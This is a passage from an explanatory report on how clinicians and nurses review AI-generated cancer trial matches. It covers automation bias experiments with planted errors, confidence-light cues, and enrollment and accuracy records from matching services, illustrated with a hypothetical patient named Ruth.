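It could also favor the assisted group in particular. Suppose TrialGPT 2.0 wrongly labels Ruth eligible for a trial that excludes patients who have had platinum drugs. The assisted clinician follows it, while the other two correctly call her ineligible. Those two would have settled the matter by themselves, but the assisted answer creates a disagreement that the fourth clinician has to resolve. If the fourth clinician finds the AI's reasoning persuasive, the AI's mistake becomes the reference. The assisted clinician is then scored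 as correct and the unassisted clinician as wrong.

The unassisted answers could reopen a case in the same way, so the procedure does not automatically favor AI. The risk that it does is greatest if the fourth clinician could see the AI's explanation or knew which answer came from an assisted review. Every error scored against either group also depended on the fourth clinician's judgment, because a clinician could differ from the reference only when the three had disagreed.

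Only a large bias could produce the whole difference between 14 and 1, because the fourth clinician would have had to overrule the unassisted clinician wrongly in most of the 14 pairs. The difference between 94.0% and 94.2% is two pairs, which is far too small to support a claim either way. A cleaner design would score both groups against clinicians who had no contact with the AI or the answers being tested.

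### A randomized trial in heart failure

In the closest comparison outside oncology, Unlu and colleagues randomly assigned 4,476 people who might qualify for a heart failure trial to manual or AI-assisted prescreening (*Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models*, JAMA, 2025). Prescreening found 458 eligible patients in the AI-assisted group and 284 in the similarly sized manual group. In the AI-assisted group, 35 patients enrolled, compared with 19 in the manual group.

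*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that the software, RECTIFIER, was 97.9% to 100% accurate across 13 eligibility criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. The biggest difference was in recognizing symptomatic heart failure. Mendel's software, by contrast, was less accurate than the coordinators who used it.

RECTIFIER's task was also narrower. It applied one trial's criteria to many patients, so its developers could adapt and test it for those criteria. A service helping Ruth has to check one patient against many trials' criteria, and it can't tune its software for each trial. The heart failure result therefore shows that AI-assisted prescreening can bring more people into a trial, but it gives little indication of how many wrong matches a service's nurse would catch.

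More accurate software doesn't guarantee more enrollment either. Kern cites a randomized trial with 20,707 patients in which a model performed well but had no effect on enrollment. He attributes this largely to missing clinical facts essential for entry, which led to the rejection of 23.2% of the notifications.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

In both cancer experiments, people reviewed every case. A service can save far more time if the software decides the cases it classifies as clear and people review only the rest. MSK-MATCH, a system from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and referred the other 38.1% to people.

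Reviewers have more time for each case if they read only those that the software refers to them. With ten hours for 100 cases, they can spend six minutes on each, or almost 16 minutes if the software refers only 38. But the quality of the result then depends on how well the software identifies decisions that might be wrong. If a service has 1,000 cases and 3% of the automatic decisions are wrong, about 19 errors will remain among the 619 cases decided automatically, even if reviewers handle the other 381 perfectly.

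Kern's TrialTriage uses a language model to extract seven facts from a short description of the patient, then applies fixed rules to classify the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. If a fact is missing or unclear, the system emails the trial's investigator to ask for it, reads the reply and applies the rules again. If there is no answer, it sends a second request after 24 hours and hands the case over for manual review after 48 hours.

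This is a good way to handle a gap that the software has detected. If Ruth's creatinine result were missing, the investigator could supply it the same day instead of leaving her case unresolved. Kern tried the procedure on six ambiguous cases. Four received a definite answer, and two stayed ambiguous because the replies contained nothing useful.

TrialTriage also classified all 90 of Kern's invented patients correctly. Five human reviewers averaged 96.7% accuracy on 30 of them. But Kern built the cases from the same seven rules that the software applies, and he presents the result as a proof of concept. Real records would contain contradictions and omissions that his two- or three-sentence descriptions do not.

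An error during testing is more informative than the perfect score. In one set of 30 cases, TrialTriage disagreed with the answer key more than half the time because its rules recognized only "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", and some of the descriptions said "pancreatic cancer". Kern corrected the rule before running the final test. He could find the problem because he had an answer key, which a working service does not have. If a similar rule led software to mark patients "not eligible" with full confidence, and the service referred only uncertain cases, no reviewer would see those patients' cases.

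The errors about Ruth's platinum drug, her outdated ECOG score and her missing ATM result would go undetected in the same way, because the software would not rate those judgments as uncertain.

As a further safeguard, TrialTriage sends the investigator a final email requesting approval of all the classifications, including those the software was confident about. That is better than no review, but people approving a finished list are prone to automation bias. A service could learn more by having reviewers judge a random sample of the automatically decided cases without seeing the software's answers, then comparing the two sets of answers. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if 3% of the decisions were wrong, 50 cases would contain only one or two errors on average, and many such samples would contain none.

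### Why AI helped with some tasks and harmed others

AI assistance prevents some of a reviewer's errors and causes others. The rise from 81% to 91% for biomarkers could mean that the AI prevented 12 errors in every 100 answers and caused 2, or that it prevented 10 and caused none. For ECOG status, it must have caused more errors than it prevented.

The difference probably depends largely on how easily a reviewer can check the answer. A biomarker result usually appears in a laboratory report, so if the AI finds the right page among hundreds, the coordinator can confirm the result in seconds. ECOG status often requires a judgment based on several notes, so there may be no single passage that proves the AI wrong. Ease of checking could also explain the fall in wrongly approved trials at the National Cancer Institute. When TrialGPT 2.0 lists a specific conflict with a trial's criteria, a clinician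 can quickly compare it with a 325-word note. Neither experiment varied how easy the answers were to check, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The relative skill of the person and the software also matters. The medical reference service epocrates describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combining people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. In one example, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it reached 76%. The Parikh trial fits the pattern overall, since the coordinators outperformed the AI and did even better with its help. The National Cancer Institute experiment fits less well, because its clinicians were also better than the AI, but using the AI did not raise their overall agreement with the reference. This may be because there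 was little room for improvement above 94%.

People also find it hard to give a machine's answer the right weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. One difficulty is that the person and the software may rely on the same evidence. If Ruth's reviewer and the software both read the old note and conclude that her ECOG status is 1, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the note, even though it feels like confirmation.

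The order of work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who received it in a sequential hand-off. The meta-analysis also found that teams of people and AI outperformed either alone less often than expected. Most matching services appear to use a hand-off, in which the software finishes its list before a nurse or scientist looks at it.

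At the University of Illinois, the tumor board's clinicians searched for trials themselves while TrialGPT 2.0 ran its own search, and the board then compared the two lists. Of the 54 trials the board recommended, nine came only from the clinicians' search, and reviewers who had only checked the software's list could easily have missed them. A full second search for every patient would be expensive, but a service could have reviewers make their own judgments first on just the facts that software handles worst. For example, Ruth's reviewer could phone her and assign an ECOG score before looking at the score the software had found.

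## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice to clinicians

In both experiments with trial reviewers, the researchers could study only the errors the software happened to make. Other researchers have deliberately put errors into AI advice to see how often clinicians follow them. The main experiments of this kind concern diagnosis rather than cancer matching, but they are the most direct measurements of automation bias in medicine.

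### Why researchers plant errors

Planting an error lets a researcher change the advice while keeping everything else the same. Suppose 60 nurses review Ruth's file, including the trial that excludes her because she has had platinum chemotherapy. Twenty nurses see the trial correctly marked "not eligible", 20 see it wrongly marked "eligible", and 20 see no AI advice. Two of the nurses with correct advice approve the trial, compared with 15 of those with wrong advice and eight of those with none.

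Five of the 20 nurses given wrong advice rejected the trial, a detection rate of 25%. But eight in 20 nurses missed the platinum drug without any AI, so about eight of the 15 bad approvals would have happened anyway, and the wrong advice accounts for only about seven.

Many experiments have no comparison group that works without advice. Their result would be the difference between 15 and two nurses, which combines the harm of wrong advice (seven nurses) with the benefit of correct advice (six nurses).

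Researchers also have to decide what counts as following the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment in breast imaging, counted automation bias only when a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule excludes unrelated mistakes, but a resident could still have reached the same wrong answer without the AI.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

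Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore planted errors in a language model's advice in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, while the other half got unmodified recommendations.

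For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

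Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest couldn't have been misled by advice they never opened, so the loss was probably larger among the doctors who read it.

The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025) set out the scoring method in April, before the trial began, so the researchers could not have picked a favorable measure afterwards. The main weakness is that every doctor had access to AI advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect help to the control group rather than harm to the doctors with flawed advice, as in the example of the 60 nurses.

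### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

The best-known earlier experiment is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

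| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a manager who watched them work with good software would have had little reason to prefer one group to another. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right, but they still got it wrong more than half the time.

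In some later work, experience gave better protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans had AI marks on normal blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. With only 30 readings per group, the study can't rule out a modest effect on experts.

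Other experiments did find effects on experts. Clinicians reading chest X-rays, including some experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The same review mentions a pathology tool that improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions in hard cases.

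*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) shows how an average improvement can hide this sort of harm. It gives results for 15 cases that people judged as cancer or benign, with and without AI. With AI, people's average accuracy rose from 52% to 77% in the 12 cases where the AI was right, but fell from 57% to 27% in the three where it was wrong. Over all 15 cases, people did better with the AI, so a service that measured only overall accuracy might never notice that its reviewers did worse when the AI was wrong.

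Harm of this kind has also occurred outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, even though they could have looked at the tracing. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

### When the AI fails to raise something

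Most of these experiments test for errors of commission, in which a clinician accepts a false statement. Omissions matter a great deal in cancer matching, but they are harder to study because the clinician has no false statement to reject.

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. To find these cancers, the readers only had to search as thoroughly as they did without the AI, and did not need to overrule anything.

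The study was small and used more AI errors than a screening clinic would normally see. Its result is still worrying for matching services, because missing trials are probably harder to notice than an unmarked part of a mammogram. The study's readers could see the whole image, but a matching reviewer can't see the trials that were left out.

### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters, may explain the Parikh trial's result for ECOG status. It fits the experiments well, but most of them can't separate it from ordinary trust in the software. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their answers after seeing the AI's. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between an overlooked finding, greater trust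 in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. The residents had formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, so anchoring on that answer can't fully explain why some deferred to it.

Reviewers may also defer to AI because accepting an answer takes less work than checking it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This supports the idea that AI helps reviewers most where its answers are easy to check. It also suggests that a service could reduce automation bias by making the relevant page easier to open, without changing reviewers' attitudes.

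A heavy workload probably makes automation bias worse, since tired or hurried people are less able to check the AI's advice. But automation bias can occur without time pressure. The doctors in Lahore had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and errors in the advice still lowered their scores. The trial gave every doctor the same amount of time, so it didn't measure how much worse they would have done with less.

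The evidence that a run of correct answers builds trust is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist ten correct suggestions at the start to create trust, so they had no comparison group without the run. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, and the order did not affect whether they accepted later ones. But a few cases in one sitting may be too short a test, because a nurse who has found no error in six months has much stronger reasons to stop checking than a volunteer who has seen ten good suggestions.

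Shared responsibility might also lead people to check less. Ruth's nurse knows that an oncologist will probably read the report and that a trial site will screen Ruth again. The oncologist may assume that the nurse has checked everything. Qazi and colleagues list this diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias, but their trials did not vary who was responsible for the final decision, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

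The harm from wrong advice may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. On a virtual tumor board, a respected professor's wrong opinion could therefore mislead the other members as much as a wrong ranking from the software.

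### A traffic light for AI advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. All of them judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numeric rating and colored light for each recommendation.

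The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. The trial tested the two cues only together, so it can't show whether the light, the accuracy figure or the combination helped.

Comparing the 7.6 points gained with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial can't establish how much of the harm the cues undo. The two trials used different models, and the 14 points came from comparing flawed advice with correct advice, whereas both groups in the 2026 trial received flawed advice.

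According to a copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models gave each recommendation a confidence rating, and the average set the color of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and give a red light, while three ratings of 95% would give an orange one.

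The three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was also the model behind the advice, so it was in effect rating its own work. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5.1 to agree with them. In ordinary use, the errors would be the model's own, and it might well make the same mistakes again when rating the advice.

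Using AI raters from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors differed more from the physicians' errors than from each other's. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A human reviewer may be better able to catch an error that all three miss, unless she trusts their agreement and doesn't check.

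### If the light is wrong

A wrong rating can do harm. A red light on a good suggestion may lead the reviewer to drop a trial that would have suited Ruth, and an orange or green light on a bad one may reassure the reviewer when she should be suspicious. She is then trusting the light instead of the advice, and automation bias can affect her trust in either.

AI advice can mislead people even when the AI's confidence is high. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, the AI gave one of its three wrong answers with 94% confidence. That was higher than its confidence in seven of the 12 cases it got right, so any confidence threshold that excluded the error would also have excluded those seven correct answers. People judged the case correctly 86% of the time alone and 46% of the time with the AI.

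A rating also depends on what information the raters have. If a summary leaves out a test result, three models that read only that summary will all miss it, as would the members of a tumor board. The models therefore need the original documents too.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over six cases, so it doesn't show what happened when the light was wrong. The registry entry lists a comparison between the light's colors as a secondary aim, and a service would need that comparison before copying the design. A light that catches obvious errors but makes reviewers worse at finding subtle ones might still be worth having, but the service should know about this tradeoff. It should also test the light on errors its own software has made, not only on errors researchers invented.

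### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it, but she may still abandon a correct answer afterward. Some of the radiology residents may have done this when they trusted the AI more than themselves. The main advantage of judging first may be the record it leaves. If Ruth's nurse records an ECOG score of 3 and changes it to 1 after opening the software's summary, the service can see the change and ask why.

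The software should also work without seeing the nurse's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* analyzed 58 cases from a randomized trial and found that a model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the model answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A service that pastes the nurse's notes into a chatbot and asks for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back instead of an independent one.

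The evidence on the best order of work is not entirely clear. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 52 studies, favored simultaneous review over a sequential hand-off, according to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

But "sequential" could mean either that clinicians check the AI's finished answer or that they finish their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The summary doesn't specify which arrangement the pooled studies used. If many had clinicians judge first, the result would count against that remedy rather than against the way services work. Pooled studies also tend to differ in their tasks, software and participants, and any of these could produce a difference between arrangements.

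*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared two ways of combining physicians with the same AI system. Both improved accuracy by a similar amount, but physicians who used the AI as a "co-pilot" while they worked agreed with it less, which suggests they kept more independent judgment.

These findings support having the reviewer judge a few key facts before seeing the AI's output, which a service can arrange even when the software has already finished. They don't justify telling services to abandon review after the AI. If Ruth's nurse has to read the latest clinic letter anyway, writing down her own answers before she sees the software's list adds only a few minutes.

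### Showing sources and reasons

Showing clinicians the AI's written reasons does not reliably help them judge its advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez argues that a persuasive explanation can raise confidence without helping a clinician tell good advice from bad.

Links to sources are more promising because they let the reviewer check the claim against something the AI did not write. Sánchez cites a review of safety measures for language models that recommends identified sources, visible uncertainty and clear rules for referring cases onward, rather than written justifications alone. The recommendation is sensible, but it isn't trial evidence that source links help reviewers catch more errors.

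Links to sources help only if reviewers open them, but a service can measure how often they do. If its nurses open the source for only 2% of the facts they approve, adding more links is unlikely to help.

### Training and warnings

In the 2025 Lahore trial, doctors with 20 hours of training still lost 14 points when the AI advice contained errors. Because every participant had the training, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the loss. To test that, researchers would need to train half of a group and give everyone the same flawed advice.

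General lessons about bias may be a poor use of nurses' training time. Sánchez notes that training aimed only at reducing cognitive bias has had inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as bias does. A service would probably gain more from teaching its nurses which drugs contain platinum and which of the software's fields are often out of date. These experiments haven't tested such training, but it addresses errors that a skeptical nurse without the relevant knowledge would still miss.

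Warnings seem even weaker, since clinicians followed wrong chest X-ray advice from a system they had been warned about. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help the reviewer decide which of 20 suggestions to open, and it mostly protects the company.

### A second reviewer and planted cases in routine work

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of wrong suggestions would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. Their misses are unlikely to be independent, because both reviewers will find the same errors difficult. If the first nurse catches 60 of 100 errors, the 40 she misses are harder than average, so the second might catch only ten of them, giving 70% in total.

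The second nurse will do worse if she can see that a colleague has already approved the list, because she then has two pieces of advice to defer to. The experiment with human and AI labels suggests that a person's wrong advice can mislead her as much as a machine's. None of these trials tested a second reviewer against planted AI errors, so the benefit of adding one is uncertain. The money may be best spent on a second reviewer who has different knowledge and works from the records without seeing the first decision, such as a molecular scientist after a nurse.

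Planting test cases in routine work measures how often reviewers catch errors under normal conditions. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed may also improve their work. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and argues that they were designed with too little attention to human learning. Test cases could give reviewers at matching services feedback that they may otherwise lack.

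No trial evidence here shows that test cases make reviewers more careful, or that any effect lasts. Reviewers might learn to recognise the tests, especially if the planted errors look unlike the software's usual ones. A service could avoid this by using real errors from the past, including cases where the software left out a good trial. It would also have to remove the test reports before they reached patients, because missing one would be worse than most of the errors it was studying.

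### How far the results apply to cancer matching

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most evidence concerns diagnostic interpretation and less concerns treatment decisions. The studies usually measure performance on short tasks rather than what happens to patients. Experiments with written cases, mammograms, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms have found that wrong advice can override a clinician's own judgment. The same probably happens in cancer matching, but these experiments don't establish how large the effect would be there.

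Differences in time could make the effect larger or smaller. The Lahore doctors had 12.5 minutes for a short written case. A matching reviewer might have an hour but hundreds of pages to read. That leaves her less time per fact, and she probably depends on the software's summary more than a doctor reading half a page does.

Specialist knowledge should help, judging by the mammography and aneurysm studies, but years of experience in a neighboring field may not help much.

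The experiments also contained far more errors than a good service's software should make. The AI was wrong in half of the cases seen by the Lahore doctors who were given flawed advice, and in 30% of the 40 main cases in the mammography study. People who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and start checking, so reviewers who see one error in 50 suggestions could be more likely to miss it. But rare errors also harm fewer patients. These experiments measure the harm when the AI is wrong, so they can't show whether using it is worthwhile overall.

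The overall effect of AI advice can be good. In a Swedish breast screening trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez describes, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Some readers presumably followed wrong advice on some scans, but the gains were larger than the losses.

The same could happen in matching as models improve. Suppose older software makes 100 errors in 1,000 suggestions and reviewers catch 60, leaving 40. Newer software makes only 30 errors in 1,000, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only six, leaving 24. Patients are better off, although the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. However, the reviewers the service pays now catch far fewer errors, and the 24 that remain looked right to a reviewer.

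ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 are no longer the strongest models, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to see than the ones researchers planted. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that epocrates describes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports its results. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but where the AI was already better than the people, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

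A reviewer who repeats a task the software does better may therefore add errors. She is more useful when she can do something the software cannot, such as call Ruth and learn that her ECOG score is out of date.

Long-term use of AI could weaken even good reviewers' skills. The experiments lasted hours at most, while a nurse at a matching service may use the same software daily for years. Sánchez describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The patients or the season might explain some of the fall. If lost skill explains it, a nurse who stops searching for trials herself may become worse at noticing when one is missing. A service would detect this only if it sometimes had her work without the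 software.

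## What records from running services show, and what they cannot show

Experiments show how reviewers behave for a few hours with errors that researchers chose. Running services have records on thousands of real patients, whose cases were reviewed by people doing their ordinary jobs. But these records mostly count approvals and seldom show whether the reviewers were right. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell matching or from a hospital that works with such a company.

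### Massive Bio's 3,804 patients

Massive Bio's study is the closest to Ruth's situation. In 2024, the company's software processed 157,367 pages of records from 3,804 patients whose cancer had spread or was progressing. It screened 23,912 candidate patient-trial pairs, and oncologists confirmed 17,912 (75%) of them, according to CancerNetwork.

Two of the company's founders, Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla and Selin Kurnaz, helped write the paper, and the company earns money by finding patients for trials. The paper passed peer review, but journal referees don't normally re-examine patients' charts.

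The median screening time was 30 minutes per patient, half for the software and half for clinical review. Patients had an average of 6.3 candidate pairs, so a 15-minute review allows about 2.4 minutes per pair. Their records averaged 41 pages, so a reviewer who read every page would have about 22 seconds for each and no time left for the trials' criteria. Research coordinators in the Parikh trial needed 37 minutes with AI just to record the facts in one chart.

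The oncologists therefore probably relied on the software's summary for much of what they confirmed and checked only selected passages.

It is unclear what confirming a match involved. For the accuracy tests, two oncologists labeled pairs as eligible or not, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This is reassuring if each worked from the records alone, but if both had already seen the software's answer, they may have agreed partly because they deferred to it. Neither CancerNetwork nor Massive Bio's press release states whether they had seen it.

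The double labeling may not cover the 17,912 confirmed matches. Massive Bio reports that the software accepted 84% of eligible pairs and rejected 84% of ineligible ones. It also reports an F1 score of 0.82, which combines the share of eligible pairs the software accepted with the share of accepted pairs that were eligible. If 75% of the tested pairs had been eligible, the F1 score would have been about 0.89. So the accuracy tests probably used a different set of pairs, unless the researchers averaged the scores in an unusual way. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes the labeled pairs as "held-out", meaning set aside for testing.

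In the press release, Kurnaz describes an F1 of 0.82 "across more than 17,000 confirmed matches". Confirmed matches alone can't produce an F1 score, because the score also depends on wrong matches and missed trials.

CancerNetwork states that about 25% of cases go to human review, but the share should be far higher if oncologists confirmed every match. They may have checked every pair for the study, while the platform normally refers only a quarter of cases to them. Or the 25% may be cases that need a second, fuller look. If the first explanation is right, most patients' matches in ordinary use would not get the check that the study describes.

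### What caused the software's errors

CancerNetwork gives the share of errors that each cause produced. The examples from Ruth's records are invented.

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confused timelines | 32% | A trial requires four weeks without chemotherapy, but her notes say only that she finished "in spring" |
| Missing structured data | 28% | Nobody entered her creatinine result in a searchable field |
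| Ambiguous or negative wording | 18% | The software reads "no sign of brain metastases" as brain metastases |
| Misread scans and faxes | 12% | A bilirubin of 1.1 becomes 11 |
| Mismatched medical terms | 10% | The software doesn't link "pancreatic cancer" to "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" |

A reviewer might catch the bilirubin error quickly because 11 is a startling value. Missing data is a harder problem because it often led the software to reject suitable trials, and the reviewer may never see those trials.

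These are errors in the software's answers, judged against the oncologists' answers, so they exclude any mistake the oncologists also made. CancerNetwork doesn't report which kinds of error reviewers were most likely to miss.

The software was also less accurate for some groups of patients. The largest gap in F1 was about seven points, between white and Black patients. CancerNetwork attributes it mainly to fragmented histories and missing data, and warns that software may make such disparities worse if it flags missing data instead of guessing. Human review could reduce the gap if reviewers spent longer on patients with poor records and phoned for the missing facts, but a median review time can't show whether they did.

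People also have to maintain the rules that the software applies to everyone. Massive Bio's system keeps them in a knowledge graph, a structured map of cancer terms and eligibility logic. Maintaining it takes a curator about 20 hours and an oncologist four hours each month. This work is separate from reviewing patients and arguably just as important, since one wrong rule about platinum drugs could affect every patient who has had FOLFIRINOX.

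### From nurse screening to enrollment

Massive Bio's study did not measure enrollment. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Help Find Trials for Patients with Rare Cancers* (2024) reports enrollment for a program that compared 840,523 patients with 74 trials over six months. The program identified more than 350,000 patients as preliminary matches, and 24,500 met the criteria for nurse screening. About 4,400 of those were matches, and 189 enrolled.

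The program belonged to a private genetic sequencing company that Cleveland Clinic does not name, and the hospital took part in the company's trial group. Tempus' *How AI is impacting the clinical trial process* (2026) describes a very similar arrangement, with nurse screening and "just-in-time" opening of trials once a suitable patient appears, so the company may have been Tempus. Dale Shepard, a Cleveland Clinic oncologist, was first author of the study. The company stood to gain from a good result, and the hospital gained access to more trials.

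Cleveland Clinic describes the program as improving enrollment but does not estimate how many patients would have enrolled without it. Some of the 189 patients might have found the same trial through their own oncologist.

Nurse screening removed about 82% of patients, so the nurses were clearly not approving everything the software proposed. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove a review is good. If one in ten of the roughly 20,100 rejected patients could have joined a trial, the program turned away more than ten times as many suitable patients as it enrolled. There could be many more among the more than 325,000 preliminarily matched patients who never reached a nurse.

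Only about 4% of the patients who passed nurse screening enrolled in a trial. Some of the others may have refused, become too ill or chosen standard treatment, and some trials may have filled up. Trial sites may also have found that some patients did not meet the criteria. Only this last group would suggest mistakes in the nurses' review, and Cleveland Clinic does not say how large it was.

Tempus gives comparable figures for 16 sites in the Exigent research network, covering 244,986 patients and 189 trials in 2022 and 2023. Its nurses reviewed 33,083 matches and put forward 6,040 patients for interventional trials, which test a treatment or other intervention, and 1,312 for observational studies, which only collect information. The confirmation rate was roughly 22%, but it can't be calculated exactly because Tempus counts matches before the review and patients after it.

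Of the 312 patient consents, 169 were for observational studies. About 13% of the patients referred to those studies consented, compared with 2.4% of those referred to interventional trials. A service could therefore raise its consent rate by suggesting more observational studies, even though they would offer Ruth no new treatment.

Tempus has also published results for Patient Query, an AI agent that answers questions about patients' records. Across eight trials and 9,875 patients, it screened out about 72% of patients (roughly 7,100 people) as not currently eligible. Tempus says the tool did so "appropriately" but doesn't describe anyone checking a sample of those patients. If the tool was wrong about 2% of them, about 140 eligible patients lost the chance of a nurse's review.

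The number of patients identified as potential matches after nurse review rose by 27.31% with Patient Query. The nurses may have spent less time on unsuitable patients and so found more who were suitable. They may also have become more willing to approve the patients the software sent them, which would raise the number too. Tempus does not say how many of the extra patients enrolled.

The company reports 94.39% accuracy across 196 reviewed queries, which corresponds to 185 correct and 11 wrong. This figure doesn't measure whether nurses noticed the software's errors. Accuracy for individual queries ranged from 84.62% to 100%, so nurses would benefit from knowing which questions the software handles worst.

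### A Chicago tumor board that searched separately

At the University of Illinois Cancer Center in Chicago, clinicians and TrialGPT 2.0 searched for trials separately, so the results show what each missed. Fang and colleagues followed 27 cases that the center's precision oncology tumor board reviewed from February to July 2026. Both searches started from the same case summary, and the board then chose from the two lists.

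The board chose 54 trials. The software alone had found 37 of them, the clinicians alone had found nine, and both had found eight. The clinicians' search found a chosen trial for 11 patients, and adding the software's list raised that to 21.

The software helped a great deal, but it also missed nine of the 17 chosen trials that the clinicians had found.

In three cases, every chosen trial came from the clinicians because TrialGPT 2.0 had applied the criteria too literally. For example, it counted chemotherapy given for a mistaken diagnosis as earlier treatment. A service where a nurse checks only the software's matches could have told these three patients that it had found no trials worth pursuing.

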